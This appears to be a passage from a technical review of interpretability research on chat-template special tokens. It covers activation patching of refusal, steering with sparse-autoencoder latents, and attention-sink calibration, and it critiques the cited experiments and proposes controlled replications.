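Attention heads differ in how much they affect refusal. Leong and colleagues therefore ranked the heads by the effect of replacing the template's and the instruction's values together, then patched them cumulatively, starting with the most important. Patching the template's values in a small number of heads moved the reading substantially, while patching the instruction's values in the same heads made little difference. In most of the models, a large gap between the two remained as they added more heads.

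The ranking may explain part of the early lead. If the last token reads mostly from the template, the heads with the largest combined effect, which are ranked first, will tend to be ones that read from the template. The gap that remains once many heads are included is harder to explain this way.

The instruction still matters, because any difference between the template tokens' value vectors in the two prompts must have come from it. When the experiment replaces only the instruction's values, the template tokens still hold information from the harmful request. The patch therefore shows that the last token reads a summary of the request from the template tokens, even though the original words are still available.

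The probe is weaker evidence because its labels describe the kind of request, not what the model did. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so a change in the probe's reading could partly reflect other differences between the two sets, such as the typical first word of an answer. Zhao and colleagues' results ease these concerns somewhat, since the vectors at the last template token followed refusal more closely than harmfulness in the three models they tested. The patch is also a cleaner test than their deletion of the template tokens because it keeps the prompt's normal format.

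It is unclear whether the effect requires template tokens. They come after the whole request and directly before the answer, and the summaries at "movie" and "feels" suggest that ordinary words in a similar position can also collect information from earlier text. A researcher could insert a short fixed sentence between the instruction and the template, then patch its value vectors as well. If patching the sentence produced much of the effect, position would be the better explanation. If the effect still came from the template tokens, chat training has probably taught the model to collect the information there.

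## Steering with sparse-autoencoder features of special tokens

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, often at a strength the model would never produce by itself, whereas patching removes or exchanges information already in the model. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, an earlier version of *Breaking the Block*, that chat models gave better answers when steered with a latent that fires strongly on a special token. This is surprising, because a latent that mainly marks the start of a turn has no obvious connection to answer quality.

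### From 1,000 prompts to three examples

Li and colleagues randomly split 1,010 sampled instructions into 1,000 for choosing latents and 10 for judging the steered answers. They chose the strongest latent on each special token, based on the activation averages described earlier. These were latent 13794 for the turn-opening token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and latent 22642 for the header-opening token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

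They then steered each model along its latent's direction with $\alpha$ set to 0, 15, 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each combination of prompt and strength gives one answer.

The ten prompts include a coding question, a request for a branding strategy and a request to find the smallest prime factor of a large number. Li and colleagues discuss the answers to three others. One asks for the profession of Elsie Marley, one is a misspelt French request for a cover letter, and one asks in Chinese for the main difference between a hammer and a magnet. They report that moderate steering improved the answers:

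| Prompt | Helpful strengths, Qwen | Helpful strengths, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Elsie Marley's profession | 25 to 75 | 15 to 25 |
| French cover letter | 50 to 100 | Up to about 25 |
| Hammer and magnet | 25 to 100 | Up to 25 |

Above these ranges, Qwen made up facts, changed language or repeated itself, and Llama quickly became repetitive. Li and colleagues describe this as an inverted U, in which quality rises with steering strength and then falls.

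The hammer question is an example of the reported improvement. Without steering, Qwen answered in one paragraph of about 120 Chinese characters. It described a hammer as a tool that provides mechanical force and a magnet as an object that attracts materials such as iron, and concluded that the two differ in function and properties. With steering at a strength of 100, the answer was nearly three times as long. It added what a hammer is made of and what kinds of magnets exist, listed two numbered differences, and ended with the same conclusion.

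The helpful ranges agree less across prompts than the table suggests. At a strength of 100, Li and colleagues found made-up information in Qwen's answer about Elsie Marley but improvements on the other two prompts. Of the strengths they list, only 50 falls in all three of Qwen's ranges. One range ends at 75, which they don't list, so they either ran an extra test or estimated the limit.

### Strength relative to natural activation

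A strength of 25 means little without knowing how strongly the latent normally fires. Dividing the helpful strengths by each latent's average peak on its special token gives very different ranges:

| | Qwen, latent 13794 | Llama, latent 22642 |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak on its special token | 39.9 | 4.4 |
| Helpful strengths over the three prompts | 25 to 100 | 15 to 25 |
| Helpful strengths as multiples of the peak | 0.6 to 2.5 | 3.4 to 5.7 |

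These multiples do not depend on the length of the decoder directions, because the same direction multiplies both the added strength and the natural strength. Llama's range starts above the end of Qwen's, whereas one might expect the two to overlap if features of special tokens acted as a general control for answer quality.

The choice of strengths could explain part of this gap. Qwen's range of 0.6 to 2.5 times the natural peak would correspond to strengths of about 3 to 11 in Llama, but Li and colleagues tested no strengths between 0 and 15. Llama's answers might also have improved at these lower strengths. The upper limits would still differ by a factor of more than two.

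The size of the residual vectors matters as well. Suppose the vector at an ordinary token has length $L$ and an experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length $\alpha$. RMSNorm then shrinks the original content to

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+\alpha^2}}$$

of its former size. For a vector of length 100, this is 97% at a strength of 25, 71% at 100 and 45% at 200. For a vector of length 20, it is already down to 62% at a strength of 25 and 20% at 100. A model with shorter vectors should therefore break down at lower strengths, whichever latent the experimenter uses.

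Llama's vectors seem to be shorter. On the word "assistant", the five most active latents average between 0.40 and 0.46 in Llama and between 3.7 and 5.7 in Qwen, about ten times as much. This comparison assumes that both SAEs have decoder directions of length 1, which seems likely. Li and colleagues take Llama's narrow range as a sign that it benefits less from steering, but steering at the same strength may simply disturb Llama much more.

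### Where the edit applies

Li and colleagues do not make clear which token positions they edited. The steering formula suggests an edit at every token, but the captions describe the steering as "focusing on" the word "user" and the turn-opening token. That phrase could mean the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, or the positions that were edited. The captions are not a reliable guide, because the caption for one of the Llama examples names Qwen's turn-opening token, which does not exist in Llama.

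What the steering strengths mean depends on which tokens are edited. At a turn-opening token, latent 13794 is already active at about 39.9, so adding 25 to 100 would raise it to between 1.6 and 3.5 times its usual level. At an ordinary word, where the latent may normally be silent, the same edit would create an activation of 0.6 to 2.5 times its usual level at a turn marker, and later layers may never have encountered the signal there.

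Li and colleagues also don't make clear what $z$ stands for in $z'=z+\alpha d_k$. An earlier section took it to be the SAE's code, but the code has the wrong number of entries to be added to $d_k$. Instead, $z$ seems to be the residual vector itself, because they label the answer at a strength of 0 the "raw output". If they had replaced the model's vectors with SAE reconstructions, even that answer would not be raw. They have released their code, so checking the steering script should answer both questions.

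### The evidence for better answers

Li and colleagues support the claim of improvement only with printed answers and written descriptions of them. They don't score the quality of the steered answers, compare the latent's direction with a random direction of the same length, or show the results for the other seven prompts. In the limitations of the earlier version, they describe the steering experiments as preliminary.

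When each prompt is tested at several strengths, a range that seems to help can easily appear by chance. Suppose steering has no effect on quality, and each answer at strengths of 15, 25, 50 and 100 independently has an even chance of looking better than the unsteered one. On average, half of all prompts would then have at least two neighbouring strengths that look better. That would be about five of the ten prompts, more than enough to supply three examples.

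Greedy decoding makes such chance differences more likely. If two next tokens have probabilities of 41% and 40%, a small edit can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. The new answer might be better, but the unsteered model could have produced it almost as easily with random sampling.

The cover letter may be an example. Without steering, Qwen replied in French that it could help, then asked about the job, the company, and the user's skills and goals. With steering at a strength of 25, it wrote a sample letter immediately. Both are reasonable responses to a three-word request, and which is better may depend on whether the user wants a template or a personal letter.

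The steered answer also has an obvious fault, since its first sentence is in French but the letter itself is in English. Li and colleagues treat changes of language as a symptom of strengths above 100, but this one appears at 25, below the range they consider helpful for this prompt. Quality therefore doesn't follow a simple inverted U as strength increases.

The Elsie Marley question has a correct answer, so accuracy matters most in judging the responses. Li and colleagues describe the answers' politeness, detail and engagement, but they don't report whether moderate steering made Qwen more accurate. They do note that the steered Llama answers lacked factual substance.

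Two of the unreported prompts would have been better tests. The prime factor question has a single correct answer, 71. The other prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of an article about a half marathon, so a model that writes more when steered would do worse on it.

### Reasoning, disturbance, length or attention sinks

In the later version of the paper, Li and colleagues suggest that these latents encode "meta-cognitive" aspects of reasoning, meaning that they regulate coherence, relevance and organisation rather than specific content. In support, they argue that steering helped with different tasks in different languages without pushing the answers towards a particular topic. But an effect unrelated to reasoning could also appear across tasks and languages.

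A general disturbance explains the collapse at high strengths without any reference to the meaning of the latent. Take two tokens whose residual vectors have length $L$ and are perpendicular to each other. If an experimenter adds the same vector of length $\alpha$ to both, perpendicular to each of them, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{L^2+\alpha^2}$$

With $L=100$, this is 0.06 at a strength of 25, 0.5 at 100 and 0.8 at 200. As the strength increases, later layers can distinguish the tokens less well, so the model loses information about what it has already written. This naturally leads to repetition, and almost any direction should produce it if the edit applies at every position.

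The improvement at moderate strengths may be mostly a change in length. Readers often judge longer, more structured answers to be better, and the steered answer about the hammer had more detail but the same conclusion. This latent could plausibly make answers longer. In a chat template, the turn-opening token is followed by a role name and never by the turn-closing token, so adding the turn-opening token's direction could make the model less likely to close its turn.

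For example, a model with a 25% chance of stopping after each sentence writes four sentences on average. If steering lowers that chance to 10%, the average rises to ten. If the chance falls to nearly zero, the model keeps writing after the answer is complete. A lower chance of stopping could therefore explain both the detailed answers at moderate strengths and the repetition at high ones. The answer about the hammer still ended with a turn-closing token at a strength of 100, so steering had not made stopping impossible at that strength. Measuring the probability of the turn-closing token at the end of each unsteered answer, with and without the edit, would test this explanation.

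Steering with latent 13794 might also affect attention sinks, since the latent could represent the massive activations at position 0 rather than the start of a turn. In that case, adding its direction at every position would make other tokens' keys more similar to the first token's key, which could draw attention away from the first token, as happens in texts that repeat a single token. Heads that are normally idle would then start adding content to the residual stream.

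The steering strengths make this explanation less likely. If the latent's direction has length 1, steering at 100 can add at most 100 to any channel, which could not by itself give an ordinary token massive activations. It is also unclear why activating idle heads would improve an answer. Measuring the attention that position 0 receives at each strength would show whether steering affects the sink.

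Answer length is the best-supported explanation for the published improvement, though the evidence comes largely from a single pair of answers. The best-supported explanation for the collapse is that steering disrupts the model in a general way. The meta-cognitive explanation makes a stronger claim than either, and none of the published results require it.

### Matching the strength of two directions

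A random direction is the obvious control for a general disturbance, but it must be equally strong, and equal strength can be defined in more than one way. Qwen2.5-7B's residual vectors have 3,584 channels, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{3584}\approx0.017$ with any direction the model uses. A random vector of length 50 may therefore change the output less than 50 units of latent 13794. If so, the comparison would show that the model is sensitive to the latent's direction, but not that the direction improves answers.

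The alternative is to scale up the random vector until it changes the model's predictions by the same amount. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice between these two controls can change an experiment's result. They studied grammar in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B using pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and the other with a plural one. They replaced the strengths of a group of 6 or 12 latents in one sentence with those from the other, and counted a transfer if the model then preferred the other sentence's verb, "is" or "are".

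For the same latents, they calculated the strengths in two ways. One used the SAE's own encoder, and the other used a least-squares fit that reconstructed the vectors at least as accurately. This gave two versions of each edit. They rescaled the second version to match the first, either in total length or in the KL divergence between the model's original and edited predictions. They then compared how far each version moved the score gap between "is" and "are". The table shows their results for 304 new inputs in Llama, where the edit based on the encoder produced 175 transfers:

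| Matched by | Average difference between the two edits | Transfers lost | Transfers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |

The two edits agree on every input when they are matched by KL divergence, but sometimes appear to have different effects when they are matched by length.

However, matching KL divergence isn't always better. In a test of "himself" and "herself" with 24 inputs, the average difference was 0.085 after matching total length and 0.047 after matching KL divergence, but only 0.012 after matching the length separately at each position. The two edits pointed in nearly the same direction but distributed their length differently across the sentence. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues left the two answer words out of the KL calculation, the differences were smaller than with no rescaling for subject and verb, but larger for gender.

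A latent and a random direction have far less in common than two estimates of the same latents, so the choice of control could matter even more for the steering experiment. Using both would be safer. For a random direction $u$ of length 1, the strength $\beta$ that matches the KL divergence satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_t^{\beta u}\big)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_t^{\alpha d_k}\big)$$

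Here $p_t$ is the unsteered model's prediction at position $t$, and the superscripts mark predictions with each edit in place. Both sides should use the text of the unsteered answer, because the steered answers would soon diverge and the comparison would involve different texts. Researchers should also set $\beta$ on separate prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues matched each input using its own output, so they treat the results as a diagnostic rather than a practical method.

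### Choosing latents and baselines

Li and colleagues chose latents by how strongly they respond to the input, but steering depends on how a direction changes the output. A latent can identify the turn-opening token perfectly even if later layers barely use its direction. A latent with a clear meaning may also be of little use for steering. In tests on three language models, interpretability correlated with steering performance, but the correlation disappeared among latents selected for their large effect on next-token predictions.

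What a special-token latent represents is a separate question from how steering with it affects answers. Latent 13794 could improve answers even if it only represented a marker or a massive activation, so an improvement would not show what the latent means. A latent that accurately summarised the user's question might also have little effect when an experimenter adds its direction.

The experiment also needs a baseline without an SAE. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 steering benchmark, SAEs performed poorly compared with simple methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a partial rebuttal, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. That disagreement concerns steering in general, but it shows that a latent's usefulness can't be judged from steered answers alone. The most relevant baseline for Li and colleagues' result is an instruction to answer in more detail. If adding that sentence to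 the prompt produces the same improvement, the latent offers no practical advantage and may just make answers longer.

### A decisive replication

Ten prompts are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If steered answers win half their comparisons on average, the 95% margin of error for the win rate is about 31 percentage points with 10 prompts and 5 points with 400. Even eight wins out of ten would not be convincing, because a split at least that uneven occurs by chance 11% of the time.

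A replication with 400 prompts could include open questions, mathematics problems with a single answer and tasks with a strict length limit. It should use both models and set strengths as multiples of each latent's natural peak, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6. This would cover both helpful ranges and fill the gap below 15 in Llama. The following comparisons would separate the possible explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
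|---|---|
| 20 random directions with the same length as the edit | Any vector of this length helps |
| 20 random directions with the same KL divergence | Any equally large change to the predictions helps |
| Other latents that fire on the same special token | Only the most active latent helps |
| No steering, with an instruction to answer in detail | Longer answers look better |
| No steering, with random sampling | Greedy decoding missed an equally likely answer |

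Researchers should choose the best steering strength for each direction on half of the prompts and report results only for the other half. They should run the same search for random directions, because a latent tested at five strengths has an unfair advantage over a control tested at one. The judges should see the two answers in random order without knowing which is steered. For problems with one correct answer, accuracy can replace their judgement.

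If random directions with the same KL divergence produce the same improvement, the effect comes from general disturbance. If the improvement disappears among answers of similar length, or if the instruction to give more detail works just as well, the improvement comes mainly from length. To test the sink explanation, researchers would need to compare latent 13794 with another direction that changes attention to position 0 by the same amount. The meta-cognitive explanation would become more plausible if steering led to more correct answers to the mathematics problems and none of the controls did.

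The claim that latent 13794 regulates reasoning would also need evidence that the latent contributes to reasoning when nobody is steering the model. Li and colleagues only increased its activation. Templeton and colleagues' latent for errors in code was convincing partly because changing it in either direction had the expected effect. If latent 13794 regulates reasoning, setting it to zero wherever it normally fires should make Qwen's answers less coherent or less accurate. If the answers stay the same, the model doesn't normally depend on the latent for this purpose, even if adding more of its direction is useful.

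## Changing where an edit is applied and how much attention sinks receive

Li and colleagues don't say clearly which tokens they edited, so we can't tell from their steering results whether the position of an edit matters. Other researchers have tested this more directly by adding a direction only at some tokens. In a separate group of experiments, researchers changed how much attention the sinks receive without editing the residual stream.

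### Steering at a single newline

In their study of function tokens, Zhang and colleagues also steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with the three latents described earlier: 15261 ("Speak Chinese"), 9591 ("Russia") and 13751 ("UK"). They added the latents' directions only at the last newline of the prompt, at layer 26 of 42.

The unedited model answered "Where is Mount Fuji?" with "Japan". Adding the "Speak Chinese" direction produced the Chinese word for Japan, and adding "Russia" produced "Russia". Adding "Speak Chinese" and "UK" together produced the Chinese word for the UK. The edits did more than insert one word, since with the "Russia" direction the model also suggested Moscow State University as a university and the Alexandrinsky Theatre as a tourist attraction.

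Zhang and colleagues chose these latents in a way that makes success on their examples likely. For each trait, they wrote one prompt that called for it and 20 that did not. They copied the last newline's vector from the first prompt, added it to the last newline of the other 20, and chose the layer where this most often produced the trait. They then ranked the latents in the copied vector by strength and searched for the smallest group that still worked. The question about Mount Fuji was one of the 20 prompts, so it is not an independent test. They also report no success rates for the final latents, so the experiment shows that an edit at one newline can change an answer, but not how often it does.

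It also doesn't show that the edited token has to be a newline. An edit at the last token of the prompt directly affects the first word of the answer, whatever that token is. Once the answer starts with "Moscow", that text makes "State University" likely. Gemma's template has another newline three tokens earlier, after the end-of-turn token. Adding the same direction there would change only the position of the edited token. If the edit worked only at the last newline, that newline's position just before the answer would matter more than its being a delimiter.

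### Steering after a reasoning model's opening phrase

Steering sometimes works better when it begins later than the first token of the response. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes experiments on DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire, the interpretability company that published it, usually steers from the first token of the response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only when it began after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". From that point, steering with a latent for division could change the operation in a multiplication problem, and steering with one labelled "Answer Quickly" could shorten the reasoning.

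More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces start with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. As further evidence, it reports attention sinks near the end of the opening phrase, rather than at the very beginning of the response, where it normally sees them. Goodfire identifies these sinks by their unusually strong activations, not by the attention they receive, so they may be closer to massive activations. It also says it had not studied the effect systematically.

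A simpler explanation is that the opening is very hard to change. If "Okay," has a probability of 95% and an edit divides its odds by seven, its probability is still 73%. This would explain why the opening persists under steering, but if the edit continues after the opening, it would not explain why the later reasoning persists too. Alternatively, steering from the first token may disturb the sinks near the end of the phrase. Steering from the first token but skipping those sinks would test this.

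The strength of the edit complicates comparisons between edit positions in R1. For some latents, Goodfire found that very strong steering made the model return to its original behaviour, and even stronger steering made the text incoherent. A position could therefore seem ineffective because the edit there was too strong, so each position needs to be tested at several strengths.

### Steering a random share of tokens

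Most steering methods edit every token that the model generates. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They built a direction from the ten SAE latents that best distinguished texts with a target property, such as fear, from neutral texts. At each token, they added the direction with probability $p$.

In Llama, editing half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language that came from editing all of them. For fear and sadness, editing 70% of tokens achieved more than 75% of the full effect. In Gemma, editing fewer tokens also made the text less repetitive.

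An unedited token can still attend to edited tokens, and it also follows text that the steering has already changed. The classifier scores may also understate the difference. In one printed example, a text with every token edited and a text with half its tokens edited both scored 0.98 for fear, which is so close to the maximum that more steering couldn't raise the score much.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tried editing only the first 32 or 64 tokens, with one coin flip to decide whether to edit the whole window. For fear in Llama at $p=0.5$, flipping a coin for each token was about twice as effective as using the 32-token window. This comparison favours the per-token method because it edits more tokens, on average 64 in a 128-token text compared with 16 for the window method.

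The window method also leaves half of the texts unedited at $p=0.5$, so its average gain is about half of what it would be if it always edited the window. Always editing the first 32 tokens should therefore have worked about as well as editing a random half of all tokens, so early positions may be better places to steer than the published comparison suggests. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of flipping a coin for each token depends on the task when both methods make the same number of edits.

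Random positions are a useful control for claims about special tokens. If turn markers or newlines are particularly good places to steer, editing them should work better than editing the same number of random tokens. The coin-flip study doesn't include this comparison.

Other methods choose positions by rule or through training. According to Eshraghi and colleagues, a 2026 method steers only where the model is uncertain about the next token. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama trained a small network to choose one SAE latent for each token that Gemma 2 2B generates (*Control Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Because the latent changes along with the position, their results can't isolate the effect of either.

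Steering raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 52.06% to 55.37%. In a separate comparison, a control that only restricted the model's output to the four answer letters raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and steering reached 55.55%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving answers in the right format.

### Why steering set-ups often skip the first token

Goodfire and Cho et al. start their edits after the prompt, so they never change position 0. Some analyses of activations also leave out early tokens. *Do k-sparse autoencoders reveal thinking patterns* excludes the prompt because the begin-of-sentence token and the user marker seemed to dominate the results.

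One reason to skip the first token when steering is that normalisation shrinks a small edit there, to about 1/35 of its usual size in the earlier example. The heavy attention that the first token receives partly makes up for this. A head that gives it 80% of its attention passes on about $0.8/35\approx0.023$ of the edit's normal effect, the same as for an ordinary word that receives 2.3% of the head's attention.

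Making the edit 35 times larger would restore its effect on the value vector, but it would also change the key that makes the token a sink. If this lowered the first token's attention score by 2, its share of the attention would drop from 80% to 35%, and the combined share of all other tokens would more than triple, from 20% to 65%. The same shift would happen at every later position with a similar attention pattern, so an edit meant to add one concept could disturb many unrelated computations.

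Skipping position 0 doesn't fully avoid this problem, because sinks can also form at delimiters or in the middle of a response. Identifying the tokens with massive activations in each text and excluding those is safer.

### Moving attention away from later sinks

If the amount of attention on a sink affects so much of the model, changing it might improve the model's answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* with a method called Attention Calibration Technique (ACT). ACT counts a token as a sink in a given head if the token receives, on average, more than five times an equal share of attention.

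In Llama2-7B-chat, 48.2% of the attention sinks counted were beginning-of-sequence tokens, and almost as many were delimiters (28.5% full stops and 18.9% newlines). This fits the earlier measurements of massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

ACT leaves the first token's attention alone. It multiplies the attention on later sinks by $\beta=0.4$ and gives what this frees up to the non-sink tokens, in proportion to the attention they already have. If $S$ is the set of later sinks and $N$ the set of non-sink tokens, a non-sink token $t$ receives

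$$a'_t=a_t+(1-\beta)\Big(\sum_{s\in S}a_s\Big)\frac{a_t}{\sum_{i\in N}a_i}$$

Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to the first token, 30% to a full stop, and 15% and 5% to two words. ACT reduces the full stop's share to 12% and divides the freed 18% between the two words in proportion to their original shares. The words then receive 28.5% and 9.5%, which keeps the ratio between them at three to one.

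Not every head benefits. When Yu and colleagues calibrated one head of Llama2-7B-chat at a time, accuracy on MMLU improved in more than 76.8% of cases, but some heads lowered it by up to 0.39 points. For each type of task, they therefore selected the heads that improved accuracy on held-out samples and calibrated only those. These are the average gains without worked examples in the prompt, in percentage points:

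| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | Seven classification tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 2.61 | 3.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-30B | 7.30 | 5.12 |

Some of the averages depend heavily on small tests. Llama2-13B-chat gained 12 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and its scores there are consistent with a test of only 100 questions. Without COPA, its average multiple-choice gain drops from 2.61 points to 1.05. On MMLU, the average gain across four models was only 0.58 points.

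It is also unclear how many samples Yu and colleagues used to select heads. They report using 1,000 per dataset and describe this as less than 10% of the validation data. That description can't be accurate for every dataset, because the scores on CB, one of the classification tests, are all multiples of 1/56, which implies a test set of about 56 questions.

Moving attention in both directions gives better evidence that the sinks matter. Llama2-7B-chat scored 46.50% on MMLU without calibration, 46.82% when ACT moved attention from the sinks to other tokens, and 46.21% when the method was reversed. The score also depended on how the freed attention was distributed. Dividing it equally among the other tokens gave 46.49%, and giving it all to the answer choices gave 45.24%. The differences are small, but they suggest that ACT works best when it preserves the proportions in which a head already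 attends to the other tokens.

### Scaling attention to the first token

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, change the attention on the first token instead. They multiply its weight $a_0$ by a factor $\gamma$ and rescale all the weights so that they still sum to one:

$$a'_0=\frac{\gamma a_0}{D}, \qquad a'_i=\frac{a_i}{D}\ \ (i\ge1), \qquad D=1+(\gamma-1)a_0$$

Every other token's weight changes by the same factor, $1/D$. The more attention the first token already receives, the larger the effect:

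| First token's share before | $\gamma$ | First token's share after | Factor for every other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 66.7% | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 85.7% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.3% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 14.3% | 0.95 |

Han and colleagues first applied one value of $\gamma$ to every head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On three tests, they compared changing attention to the first token with changing attention to the second, third, middle or last token. Changing attention to the first token gave the largest and most stable gains. Sentiment classification on SST-2 improved with more attention to the first token, while BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and LogiQA (logical reasoning) improved with less.

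The full method sorts heads by whether extra attention to the first token helps or hurts accuracy, then scales only the larger group. Han and colleagues choose the group and the value of $\gamma$ on labelled validation examples. A second version uses no labels and chooses the settings that make predictions most certain. The labelled version raised average accuracy on seven classification tests by 11.71 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 13.09 in Qwen-2-7B and 4.20 in DeepSeek-R1-14B. Llama's gains were smaller outside classification, at a relative 4.5% on question answering and 2.1% on dialogue.

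The large classification gains may partly come from correcting how the model answers. Before tuning, Llama scored 44.60% on SUBJ, worse than random guessing between its two classes. It also scored 73.20% on SST-2 but 89.20% on MR, although both tests ask whether a film review is positive or negative. Tuning raised the SST-2 score to 91.60%, close to the score on MR. The model could evidently judge sentiment already, so its low initial score on SST-2 may reflect the prompt or a bias towards one label. Restricting the output to valid labels, as Cho and colleagues did on MMLU, would show how much of the gain comes from format. Comparing how often the model chooses each label before and after tuning would reveal any bias.

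Han and colleagues also tested ACT on the same Llama model. It raised accuracy on SST-2 from 73.20% to 85.00% but lowered it on BoolQ from 69.60% to 58.60%, so a setting that helps one task can hurt another in the same model. Han and colleagues have a competing method, and the settings they used may not suit ACT. But Yu and colleagues' own results also show a loss on BoolQ, though a smaller one, of 1.20 points in Llama2-7B-chat.

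### Sinks as volume controls

Han and colleagues say that more attention to the first token flattens the attention on the remaining tokens, and that less attention sharpens it. This is true of the absolute differences between weights but not of their ratios. If a head gives one word three times as much attention as another, it still does so after the change. What changes is clearer from the head's output:

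$$o'=\frac{\gamma a_0v_0+\sum_{i\ge1}a_iv_i}{D}$$

The first token's value vector $v_0$ is usually short. If it is close to zero, the new output is about $o/D$, so the head adds the same mixture of information as before, but more or less of it. In the table's first row, the output becomes 67% larger. Scaling the first token's attention therefore works much like the gates described earlier, except that it can also amplify a head. Later layers receive different inputs as a result, so their relative attention to each word can change.

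A gain from reweighting attention is not evidence that the sink holds useful content. In Llama 3.1, the begin-of-text token has the same vector before every film review, so attending to it more gives the model no information about whether a review is positive. The gain on SST-2 must come from changing the balance between the first token's constant contribution and the content of the other tokens. Multiplying each head's output by $1/D$ without changing its attention would test whether the output's size alone explains the improvement.

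ACT's results are harder to interpret because ACT changes attention to later delimiters, whose value vectors can depend on the text. Reducing attention to a full stop could amplify the words around it, remove a summary stored at the full stop, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the original attention weights and replacing the full stops' value vectors with their means, which would remove only the text-dependent content.
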